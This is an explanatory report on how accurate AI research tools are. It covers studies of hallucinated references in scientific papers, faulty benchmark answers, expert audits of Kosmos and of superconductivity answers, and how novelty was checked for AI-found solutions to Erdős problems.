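Some references in scientific papers are invented. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Some references had always been untraceable because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team counted only the rise above the rate before ChatGPT. By August 2025 this excess was 0.21 percent of references in bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent in arXiv and 1.91 percent in SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. If the trend held until December, the four archives gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

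Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues found far lower numbers in an audit published in *The Lancet*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Topaz's team found 4,046 fabricated references among about 97 million it verified, all in biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140, about twice as many, for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone.

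Differences in method explain at least part of this gap. Topaz's team counted individual fabrications and, as Practical Neurology notes, left out references without PubMed identifiers, a group that probably includes many invented ones. The team also estimated how many of its detections were correct, but not how many fabrications it had missed. Its count is therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues did not judge references one by one, so their estimate relies on the assumption that only AI has made titles harder to trace since 2022.

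Audits of single fields show the same rise. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. The share with hallucinated references rose from 0.28 percent in 2024 to 2.59 percent in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

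Xu and colleagues ran a similar audit of 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, which shows how much work it can take to check that references exist. Their software flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and sixteen assistants looked these up by hand over about a month. More than half (1,301) were real papers, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and the remaining 739 were invalid. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89 percent from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61 percent in 2025.

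An untraceable reference doesn't prove that an author used AI. Xu and colleagues found one in a 2022 security paper, which cited a conference talk that was not in the conference's proceedings. Sixteen of the papers they checked cite a real paper, on an image-recognition method called AugMix, under the wrong title. The error probably came from the citation button on a reviewing website, which supplied that title.

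Checking a handful of a paper's references can easily miss an invented one, because Zhao and colleagues found that invented references are mostly spread thinly across many papers. If one of a paper's fifty references is invented, a reader who checks five at random has a 10 percent chance of finding it. A familiar name isn't good evidence that a reference is real either, because the real scientists credited in invented references tended to be prolific, with 69 percent more publications than those credited in comparable real references.

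Peer review removes few of these errors. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained untraceable references with their journal versions and found that 85 percent of the suspected fabricated references remained. Consistent with this, 23 of 30 reviewers surveyed by Xu and colleagues said they did not check references thoroughly.

### How often people misreport their sources

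Scientists misreported their sources long before language models existed. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies in which researchers had compared about 32,000 quotations in medical texts with their sources. A quotation here means any claim that a writer attributes to a source, even in different words. They estimate that 16.9 percent of quotations were wrong in some way, including 8.0 percent that were seriously wrong. The quotations dated from 1984 to 2022, so chatbots can have caused almost none of these errors. Accuracy did not improve over that period.

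These rates depend heavily on what researchers count. An earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total error rate at 25.4 percent. Many of the studies it covered divided the number of errors by the number of references, although a paper may quote the same reference several times and misreport it each time. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) shows that the same literature gives about 24 errors per 100 references but only 14.5 per 100 quotations. When Baethge and Jergas corrected for this difference in the studies from their 2015 review, the total fell to 17.0 percent.

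Between 23 and 61 percent of the citations from the commercial deep-research agents failed, compared with the human rate of 17 percent. Part of that difference may come from the grading. Most of the medical studies used two independent human raters, while Onweller and colleagues used an automated judge that counted doubt as failure. The medical studies also vary so much that a new one could find a rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent. The best agent's rate is well inside that range, and the worst agent's is outside it. AI reports from early 2026 probably misreported their sources more often than medical authors do, but these studies don't show how much more often.

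Misreporting a source is more common than inventing one. About one quotation in six in medical papers misreports its source, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate that only about one reference in 370 in PubMed Central was invented. Confirming that every reference exists is the easiest step to automate, but it would remove only a small part of the errors. An AI that draws on these papers can also report them accurately and still repeat a human author's misquotation.

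### When the source is wrong

A retracted paper is the simplest case of a source that can no longer be relied on. Retraction Watch's *Guest post* revisits, after 20 years, a case report in *The Lancet* about codeine and breastfeeding that has since been retracted. An AI could cite that report correctly and describe it accurately, and the claim would pass the first five steps. A retraction doesn't make every sentence in a paper false, but the claim then needs support from another source. A paper that hasn't been retracted may still be unreliable, because journals act slowly. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 percent of the papers his team had flagged for fabricated references were still uncorrected.

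Superseded papers are harder to catch because they usually carry no warning. For example, if an AI wrote that a quarter of quotations in medical journals are wrong and cited the 2015 review, the reference would be real and the number would match, but the claim would be out of date even without a retraction. The scientist would have to know, or find out, that a later review by the same team gave a lower estimate and explained why the old one was too high.

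Papers can also be wrong, which is a problem when evaluators grade AI against expert answers or published work. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, with 2,500 very difficult questions to test the strongest models. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI for science, audited the benchmark's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its own literature-searching agent and independent experts, and found that about 30 percent of the official answers contradicted peer-reviewed work, about 50 percent had support, and about 20 percent depended on interpretation.

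This is partly because the makers kept a question only if leading models failed to give the official answer. Even a correct response is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong, so this filter discards many sound questions and keeps nearly all the faulty ones. In a hypothetical example, if 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers and models solve 80 percent of the other 950, the filter leaves 190 sound questions and about 50 faulty ones, raising the faulty share from 5 to 21 percent. Expert review should then catch the faulty ones, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

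*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the benchmark makers' own article in *Nature*, gives a more favourable account. Each contributor had to supply a detailed solution. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then helped refine the questions, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set. After the release, the makers held a public review to correct questions that raised concern. The article appeared six months after the audit and still describes every question as having a known solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". The makers also accepted questions from unpublished research, and for those, a conflict with the literature could mean that the literature is out of date.

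A later audit of the whole benchmark supports the critics' view that many questions were faulty. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba worked with outside experts and used several models to cross-check the answers. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. Some of the repaired questions had ambiguous wording or missing information, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answers. On the questions with a faulty statement or answer, the scores of eight leading models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after the repairs, so the faults had evidently lowered their scores. However, Alibaba develops models itself, and using model answers as evidence may have biased some doubtful decisions towards the answers models tend to give.

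When an AI's claim conflicts with a published source or an official answer, either side may be wrong, and a specialist has to examine the evidence behind both. A claim that passes all six steps accurately represents a source that nobody has yet discredited, but it is true only if that source is right.

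## How accurate do specialists find these systems?

Evaluators can measure a research AI's accuracy by checking individual statements or by having experts grade whole answers with a rubric. Checking statements gives an error rate but misses omissions. A rubric can include a criterion for omissions, but a grade of "ok" doesn't show how many sentences are false. Specialists have checked statements from a data-analysis system called Kosmos and used a rubric to grade six systems' answers to questions about superconductors.

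### The Kosmos audit

The San Francisco company Edison Scientific built Kosmos to explore a dataset with little supervision. A scientist supplies the data and a broad objective, and Kosmos runs for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks that analyse the data or search the literature, then uses a shared record of the results to choose the next tasks. An average run produces 42,000 lines of code and covers 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or the code that supports it.

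Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and sorted them by whether they came from data analysis, literature review or interpretation. Expert scientists then marked each statement as supported or refuted. They checked data analysis statements by running their own analysis of the same dataset, literature review statements by searching for published evidence, and interpretation statements by deciding whether each was a reasonable inference from the report's findings.

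Edison did not give the scientists Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited. This kept an error in the code from carrying over into the audit, but it also means the audit did not measure whether the cited papers supported Kosmos's statements. A literature statement passed if any published work supported it, even if the paper Kosmos cited did not.

Mitchener and colleagues published percentages without counts. The counts in the table are the only whole numbers that fit those percentages and add up to 102.

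| Origin of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The refuted statements contained different kinds of error. In one analysis of mouse brains, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between a type of membrane fat and a small molecule called carnosine. The scientist who repeated the analysis found a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance, and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice. Another statement, based on the literature, was partly right. Carnosine does bind metals, but the evaluator found little support for the claim that it has a specialised role in cell membranes.

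One refuted interpretation was based on correct numbers. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0 percent of one class of membrane lipid in cooled mice and 30.0 percent in mice kept warm, and Kosmos described the difference as an adaptation to cold. The evaluator doubted that such a small shift would protect a membrane, and pointed out that untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6 percent. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Evaluators also noted that Kosmos makes excessively strong claims.

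Evaluators were instructed to assume that the findings behind each interpretation were correct, so the 57.9 percent measures only the last step of the reasoning. If an interpretation rests on one data-analysis finding and errors in the two steps are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 49.5 percent.

### How certain the percentages are

A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a sample. If auditors repeatedly drew random samples and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. The table uses Wilson intervals, which work well for small samples. If *p* is the share supported, *n* the number of statements and *z* = 1.96, the limits are

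(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For interpretation, *p* is 0.579 and *n* is 19. The middle of the interval is (0.579 + 0.101)/1.202, or 0.566, and each limit is 0.203 away. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 77 percent. Estimating it to within about 10 percentage points either way would take roughly 94 interpretations.

The evidence that interpretation is less accurate than data analysis is stronger than these wide ranges suggest. If the two had the same true accuracy, a gap as large as the one in the table would appear in only about 2 of 100 such samples. But this calculation and the intervals both treat the statements as independent, and the statements came from just three reports. When Kosmos mixes up the data for some mice early in an analysis, every later statement that uses those data may be wrong. The real uncertainty is therefore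 larger than the table shows.

No formula can correct for how the auditors chose the reports. Mitchener and colleagues call the three "representative" but don't explain how they selected them. The choice matters because Kosmos's results changed in several runs when the researchers prepared the input data differently, and repeated runs don't always make the same discoveries. Kosmos worked best with clearly labelled, well-formatted data, so it may be less accurate on an ordinary laboratory's files.

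Edison built Kosmos, chose the reports and organised the audit. The paper's abstract describes the evaluators as independent, but its list of contributions credits ten co-authors, including one Edison employee, with evaluating Kosmos's output, and doesn't specify who judged the 102 statements. When scientists answered "unsure" because a statement was unclear, Edison clarified it or supplied more information and asked for a definite verdict, which may have led them to rate some statements more favourably than a reader would. Edison did, however, publish its product's main weakness, an accuracy of 57.9 percent for interpretation.

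A larger random sample gives a much narrower confidence interval. In *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model*, Lu (2026) randomly sampled 500 of the database's 3,137 records, in proportion to the types of material and the temperatures it contained. In 467 of them (93.4 percent), the recorded value was in the source paper and belonged to the right material. The interval of 90.9 to 95.3 percent accounts only for chance in which records were sampled. It doesn't account for wrong verdicts, whether from a person or a program. Here a language model judged the records, and a second model from the same company gave a different verdict on 20 records.

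### Time saved and findings reproduced

Edison's best-known claim about Kosmos is that a run does the equivalent of six months of research. Collaborating academic groups read the reports and estimated how long their own laboratories would need to produce similar findings. The average of seven estimates was 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 8 months. These are collaborators' guesses about work they did not do, and the questionnaire asked for calendar time, which is longer than working time in any laboratory with several projects.

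Edison itself estimated that Kosmos did 4.1 months of expert work, allowing 15 minutes for each of 1,500 papers and two hours for each of 166 analyses, or about 707 hours in total. But a human expert would not read 1,500 papers to answer one question, so the estimate measures how much Kosmos did rather than how much of it was useful.

Neither estimate subtracts the time people need to check the output. A typical report has three or four discovery narratives with about 25 claims each. At the audited error rate, 15 to 20 claims across the whole report would be wrong, and the report doesn't mark which ones. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that finding the valuable results takes experts a lot of time and that no automated method can reliably do it.

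Three of the seven discoveries in the paper repeat other researchers' earlier results, which Kosmos did not look up. In one case the results were unpublished, so Kosmos could not have found them in its training data. Kosmos analysed brain chemistry in cooled mice and, like the original team, identified nucleotide metabolism as the main change. Its estimates for the 15 most affected substances almost exactly matched the team's (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match). Because both used the same measurements, the match is good evidence that Kosmos calculated correctly, but not independent evidence that the biological explanation is true. Kosmos also ruled out a rival explanation that depends on how fast the brain makes nucleotides, which the data could not support because they recorded only the amounts present at one moment.

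Another of the three results, about the wiring of neurons, had been online since February 2025. The team repeated the run with models trained before that date and got the same main findings. It is hard to estimate a success rate from these examples, because Mitchener and colleagues chose which runs to present and don't report how many others failed to reproduce a known result.

Researchers outside Edison have tested a few of Kosmos's claims. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three of its hypotheses about radiation biology by checking whether randomly chosen genes predicted the outcome as well as the ones Kosmos had picked. They judged one hypothesis well supported, one uncertain and one false. The one they judged false linked DNA repair to the response of a tumour-suppressing gene, but 76 percent of random gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. The data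 covered only four cell lines, which is too few to confirm or refute much.

Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that their successful result still needs a test on new data. Activity of a gene called CDO1 predicted how 16 breast cancer cell lines responded to radiation, and only 0.39 percent of random genes did as well. But Kosmos had found CDO1 by searching the same dataset. Among 20,000 genes, 0.39 percent would be 78, so a search that large will usually find some genes that fit by chance.

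### Experts grade answers about superconductors

The second study covers cuprates, copper-based compounds that conduct electricity without resistance at up to about −140 °C, a much higher limit than that of conventional superconductors. Physicists have studied them since 1986 and still disagree about how to explain this behavior. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, examines whether language models could guide a newcomer through this literature.

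A panel of 12 experts wrote 67 questions and recommended 15 review articles. The team collected the papers that these reviews cite, added 28 recent ones, and used a language model to pick out the 1,726 that report experiments. Two systems answered only from this collection: NotebookLM, a Google tool that links statements to sources, and a retrieval-augmented system that the team built to return figures as well as text. The other four, ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced 1.5 Pro, searched the web.

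The team collected the answers in December 2024. Nine experts graded them blind, each taking a subset of the questions. They scored each answer 0 (bad), 1 (ok) or 2 (good) for balance between competing views, factual completeness, succinctness and supporting evidence. Two experts also graded the relevance of images. No criterion covered accuracy alone, so the study has no figure comparable to Kosmos's 79.4 percent.

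NotebookLM scored highest on balance, completeness and evidence. *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), Google's summary of the study, ranks the team's own system second overall. Both systems had several advantages over the web systems. Their collection left out the popular articles and speculative theory papers that the web systems sometimes cited. It also included 961 experimental papers that the team had to get from publishers, while the web systems could freely read only the other 765. The collection suited the questions unusually well because the experts who wrote them had also recommended the reviews it was based on.

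Good sources don't fully explain NotebookLM's lead, because the team's own system had the same papers and did much worse. Its completeness scores did not differ significantly from those of any web system. Its evidence scores differed from those of all four, but were probably worse than those of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini. Those three differed from top-scoring NotebookLM far less sharply (*p* between 0.01 and 0.04) than the team's system did (*p* of about 0.0000002), which suggests that they scored in between. Guo and colleagues blame their system's simple method of retrieving text.

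NotebookLM also had special instructions to write for a reader with a PhD in physics, summarise the major points of view and give numerical results for each. Balance was one of the criteria, so these instructions probably raised its score. They may also have helped graders recognise its answers, although the grading was meant to be blind.

### What the panel found wrong

All six systems did well when the answer was a number. One question was at what level of doping (the concentration of added charge carriers) the electronic structure of a cuprate called LSCO changes in a certain way, and every system answered it satisfactorily.

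The systems did worse when relevant papers didn't use the words in the question. The panel asked for evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a composition at which the material changes phase at absolute zero. The experts listed ten lines of evidence, including a peak in the specific heat and a change in the number of charge carriers. The best answers included only a few of them, although the collection had papers on the others. Those papers never mention a quantum critical point, so software that selects passages by similarity to the question can easily miss them, while a physicist would know that the measurements are relevant.

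Several answers presented old claims as current. When the panel asked about the symmetry of electron pairs in cuprates, NotebookLM correctly named *d*-wave symmetry as the dominant view. It then cited early evidence that some cuprates have *s*-wave pairs, but omitted later papers in the same collection that had overturned that evidence. The same answer attributed a finding about pairing to neutron scattering. According to the panel, that technique doesn't measure pairing symmetry, and none of the cited papers mention it.

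The panel also found that the systems confused speculation with consensus. The web systems had the most trouble because they cited theory papers that offered speculative readings of experiments and left out the caveats. The answers usually sounded authoritative, so a student would have had little warning.

None of the systems could read data from a figure. To estimate the size of the vortices in these superconductors, a physicist would use the scale bar on a well-known microscope image and get a diameter of about 100 ångströms (10 nanometres). Neither of the two systems that regularly supplied images returned that one. The team's system chose figures mainly by their captions and relied on the papers' text to interpret the data. This is a serious limitation in a field where researchers often disagree about what the same plot shows.

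The panel concluded that the systems could help beginners but were unsuitable for serious scholarship without expert oversight. This conclusion applies to models from late 2024, and Guo and colleagues describe their evaluation as out of date. Some panel members had since noticed that newer models handled text better, but the team's impression was that these models still could not retrieve data figures.

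Newer models do much better on physics problems with definite answers. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined six sets of problems, including CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, the field that includes superconductivity. They repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped one. The score of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent, so faulty questions and reference answers had caused most of its apparent errors. But each problem has a single correct answer, so a model that solves nearly all of them can still be a poor guide to which cuprate experiments physicists now trust.

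### Extracting the views of a whole field

Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), a group led from MIT, are more optimistic about contested literature. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, they had a model record which explanation of superconductivity each paper supports and then added up the results, rather than asking the model for an explanation directly.

The researchers started with 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, about 18,000 papers. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and experts refined the groups into nine proposed mechanisms. GPT-5 mini scored each paper from 0 to 5 on how strongly it supported each mechanism, guided by about 25 examples that experts had scored. Of these papers, 5,446 scored above zero for at least one mechanism.

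The totals match physicists' account of the field's history. Early papers mostly support electron–phonon coupling, in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. After the discovery of cuprates, support rose quickly for magnetic fluctuations and strong repulsion between electrons. The model also linked mechanisms to the experiments physicists use to study them, such as neutron scattering for magnetic fluctuations.

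To test whether these results were robust, Cheng and colleagues took 50 random papers and varied the wording of the instructions and abstracts, the randomness setting and the model. The distribution of scores barely changed, and the ranking of the mechanisms stayed much the same. Switching models made the most difference. The tests give some assurance that the results don't depend on one choice of words.

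These checks don't establish that the scores are correct. A model that misreads one kind of abstract will probably misread a paraphrase of it in the same way. All five models came from OpenAI, so they may make the same mistakes. The sample was also effectively smaller than 50 papers. Only about 30 percent of the 18,000 papers had any score above zero, so about 15 of 50 random papers would support any mechanism, and those 15 had to test the scoring of nine mechanisms. The distribution of scores can also stay stable while the scores of individual papers change, if the errors cancel out.

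Agreement with the known history is stronger evidence, but GPT-5 mini was probably trained on that history. It could score a cuprate paper as favouring magnetic fluctuations without relying on evidence from the abstract. A more direct test would be to have physicists score a few hundred papers without seeing the model's scores, then compare the two sets. This would still be difficult, because Cheng and colleagues report that they had trouble reaching complete consensus among themselves.

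Cheng and colleagues' weighted results are a reason for caution. In one analysis, they gave more weight to papers that had many citations or used recently developed techniques. This shifted support away from electron–phonon coupling as the mechanism in elemental superconductors, such as lead and mercury. They suggest that the weighting can reveal emerging reinterpretations, but electron–phonon coupling is the textbook explanation for these metals, so the shift may be a product of the weighting. They also warn that the method doesn't distinguish findings from authors' interpretations, or supportive citations from critical ones.

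The MIT results are compatible with the cuprate panel's findings. Random mistakes about individual papers can cancel out across thousands of papers, but a student who asks one question gets one answer with all its mistakes. Errors that always go in the same direction, such as counting speculation as support, would not cancel out in either case.

### Facts, calculations and interpretation

In most of these studies, AI systems found facts and carried out calculations more reliably than they interpreted the results. Kosmos's analyses were accurate far more often than its conclusions were. The cuprate panel was satisfied with the systems' numerical answers but not with how they weighed competing evidence.

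Lu's database has a similar weakness. The extraction usually copied the right number for the right material, but it was less reliable at recognising what kind of number it was. The first judge identified 38 values that were calculated rather than measured in the source papers, and the database listed 15 of them as measurements. Someone searching for the superconductor that works at the highest temperature could easily be misled, because calculated values are most common among the highest temperatures.

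The causes probably differ between systems. Kosmos had correct numbers, but its interpretations went further than those numbers supported. The cuprate systems often failed to retrieve the paper that would have changed the answer, and this search failure can look like poor judgement. Interpretation is also harder for people, and neither the Kosmos audit nor the cuprate study had experts grade human work in the same way, so a 58 percent rate for interpretations might be poor or ordinary by the standard of published papers.

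*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (Mao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on 50 research tasks based on published physics studies. The models had to plan the work, run the calculations and explain the result without internet access. The best model, Claude Opus 5, met 85.6 percent of the criteria for setting up a problem, but 60.1 percent of those for producing the required results and 52.8 percent of those for explaining the mechanism. It answered the research question completely in 32.7 percent of attempts, and in all three attempts on only 9 of the 50 tasks.

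GPT-5.6 Sol, itself one of the seven models, did the grading. Physicists reviewed 200 of its judgements and agreed with 81.8 percent. Explanation again had the lowest score, but most of the drop came before that stage. Claude Opus 5's score fell about 25 points between setting up the problem and producing the results, and only 7 more between the results and the explanation. Some attempts failed at the explanation because the calculation had produced nothing reliable to explain.

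## How do scientists find out whether a result is new?

An AI's result can be correct and well explained but already decades old. To check whether a source supports a claim, a scientist compares the claim with one document. A claim that a result is new concerns everything ever made public, so a single earlier paper with the same result refutes it, and no search can prove it.

Earlier work can be hard to find because it may use unexpected terms, belong to another field, or appear in a side remark that no title or abstract mentions. If the earlier work was in an AI model's training data, the model can also reproduce it without opening any document, and the user sees what looks like an original argument.

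### What an empty search is worth

A search that finds nothing still counts as evidence, and its weight depends on two quantities. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone searches, that a result of this kind is new. Let *r* be the probability that the search finds earlier work if it exists. Assume also that the search produces no false matches, so it never mistakes a new result for an old one. New results then always give an empty search, and old ones do so with probability 1 − *r*. After an empty search, the chance that the result is new is

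*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

Suppose *r*, the share of old results that the search identifies, is 0.8, and 50 of 100 results are new. The search identifies 40 of the 50 old results and finds no match for the other 60. Of those 60, 50 are new, so a result with no match has a 0.83 chance of being new. If only 20 of the 100 results are new, the search identifies 64 of the 80 old ones and finds no match for the other 36. Of those 36, 20 are new, so the chance is only 0.56.

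A second search of the same quality would raise 0.56 to 0.86 only if its failures were independent of the first one's. Searches that use the same words or the same language model tend to miss the same papers.

### Problems that were only listed as open

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has collected them since 2023 on a website that marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, Mark Sellke of OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems in a post he later deleted.

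Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had solved the problems. The Decoder explains that "open" on the website means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. So the mistake was in a person's description of what the model had done, and asking what "open" meant would have prevented it.

The searches were still valuable because they found solutions that people had overlooked. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies led by OpenAI, explains why some of them had been missed. Problem 515, which concerns integrals along a path, follows from a more general theorem in a 1984 paper. That paper uses different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, so a keyword search would have had little to match. The answer to Problem 1043 was in a brief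 comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 translated and explained the German proofs so that the mathematicians could check them.

Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao then began posting searches in which GPT-5 and other models found nothing. Bubeck and colleagues call such a search a "soft certificate" that no solution has been published. According to the formula, the certificate is weak for an obscure problem, because an old solution is quite likely to exist.

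Two months later, on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that a language model had solved an Erdős problem on its own. He believed it was the first time a model had done so before any human. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts that within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős himself had settled the question, Problem 333. The correction came from a team at Google DeepMind, whose AI agent had already found that paper. Barreto had evaluated whether the proof was right, but had relied on the website to determine whether the problem was open.

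### Google DeepMind's count

That agent, Aletheia, had run on all 700 problems then marked as open between 2 and 9 December 2025. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automatic checker inside the system passed 212 of its answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians then graded these and set aside 12 as ambiguous. The table shows the other 200.

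| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, and Aletheia had found an existing solution | 5 |
| Correct by Aletheia's own argument, but people later found an earlier solution | 3 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

Three of the five apparently new answers settle only part of a problem. The team's experts judged that none of the five would merit a research paper by itself, although people and AI together later extended one into a paper.

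Finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it answered the intended question took longer than any other step, including checking the proofs. At one stage the team counted nine new solutions, but further searching and advice from outside experts reduced that to five. The earlier searches had therefore been right about novelty in at most five of the nine cases. The number may have fallen again, since Quanta Magazine and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) both report four new solutions, and Quanta counts nine old ones instead of eight.

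The three earlier solutions that people found afterwards were in unlikely places. Problem 397 was essentially a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which someone on a web forum had called "too easy". The team found nearly the whole solution to Problem 659 in a 2014 blog post while checking the literature. The team's experts eventually traced Problem 1089 to a 1981 paper that answers it in passing and whose authors apparently didn't know that Erdős had asked it.

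Mathematicians rarely repeat published results in this way. Feng and colleagues suggest that it happens so often here because the solutions are too simple to have attracted attention when people found them. They consider it highly plausible that people found even the solutions that still appear new years ago and never thought them worth publishing. A literature search can't find a solution that nobody wrote down. Formal proof can't establish that a solution is new either, because it shows only that the argument is valid.

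Even when nobody can find an earlier solution, the method may not be original. In January 2026, Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier solution. But Barreto, who is also one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance, so the main idea probably wasn't new even though the answer was.

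### Problems that many people have tried

Scientists can be much more confident that a result is new when experts have worked on the problem for decades, because those experts would probably have heard of an earlier solution. The clearest case is OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in May 2026. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, which dates from 1946, so an earlier published counterexample would have been famous. If the probability *p* that a result is new is 0.99 before the search, and the search has a probability *r* of 0.8 of finding an earlier solution if one exists, then finding nothing only raises *p* to 0.998.

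Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses this principle. The research organisation, which tracks AI progress, asked Bloom to choose unsolved problems that were both difficult and mathematically significant. He picked 68 of the 652 that remained open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per problem to produce a proof in Lean, with a $300 budget and an offline library of mathematics papers instead of the internet. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets.

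No one knew a solution to any of the 68 problems when the benchmark began, so Epoch AI concludes that a model trained before then cannot have learned one. This conclusion still depends on a search for earlier solutions, but that search is much more reliable than an "unsolved" label on an obscure problem, because specialists care about these questions. The conclusion will become less reliable as solutions are published and enter training data, so Epoch AI plans to compare later models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

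### Copying, rediscovery and retrieval

When an AI produces a result that already exists, it may have retrieved the earlier work and cited it, as GPT-5 did with the papers on the Erdős problems. It may also have rediscovered the result by reasoning that did not draw on the earlier work, or copied the work without credit. Retrieval is easy to recognise because the output includes a citation. Copying and rediscovery can produce identical proofs, so to tell them apart an evaluator needs evidence about how the model arrived at the proof.

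Feng and colleagues checked Aletheia's logs, which record the documents it opened and its intermediate reasoning. For the three solutions they class as rediscoveries, they found no sign that it had taken the answer from the earlier source. But the logs can't show what the model learned in training. On Problem 1089, Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper, yet its reasoning repeatedly mentioned that paper's sequel, which has a very similar title and some of the same authors. The team thinks this is very likely a case of what it calls "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training without attribution.

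The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had a similar experience with GPT-5, and Bubeck and colleagues include it as a cautionary tale. The two wanted to know the smallest number of checks that a certain error-correcting code needs for a network of *n* points. After several faulty arguments, GPT-5 gave an elegant proof that the code needs at least *n*/2 checks, rounded down. The researchers then found a construction that uses only that many, and believed they had settled a question they had wondered about for years.

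The researchers soon learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's half of their proof was exactly the same as Alon's. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro in a new conversation for any information about the question, it gave the answer and named Alon's paper. In the original conversation, the researchers had asked for a proof, not for earlier work. A separate request for earlier work takes little effort, although it can miss papers, like any search.

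Dates can provide stronger evidence that a model rediscovered a result rather than copied it. Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, a standard method for finding the minimum of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The paper proved that a certain property holds for steps of up to 1/*L*, where *L* measures how quickly the slope can change. GPT-5 Pro extended the limit to 1.5/*L*. The paper's second version, already online, had reached 1.75/*L*, the best possible value. Copying is very unlikely because the paper was too recent to be in the model's training data, the log showed no web search, and the model's proof differed from the published one. The result was not new, but it is good evidence that the model can derive results of this kind itself.

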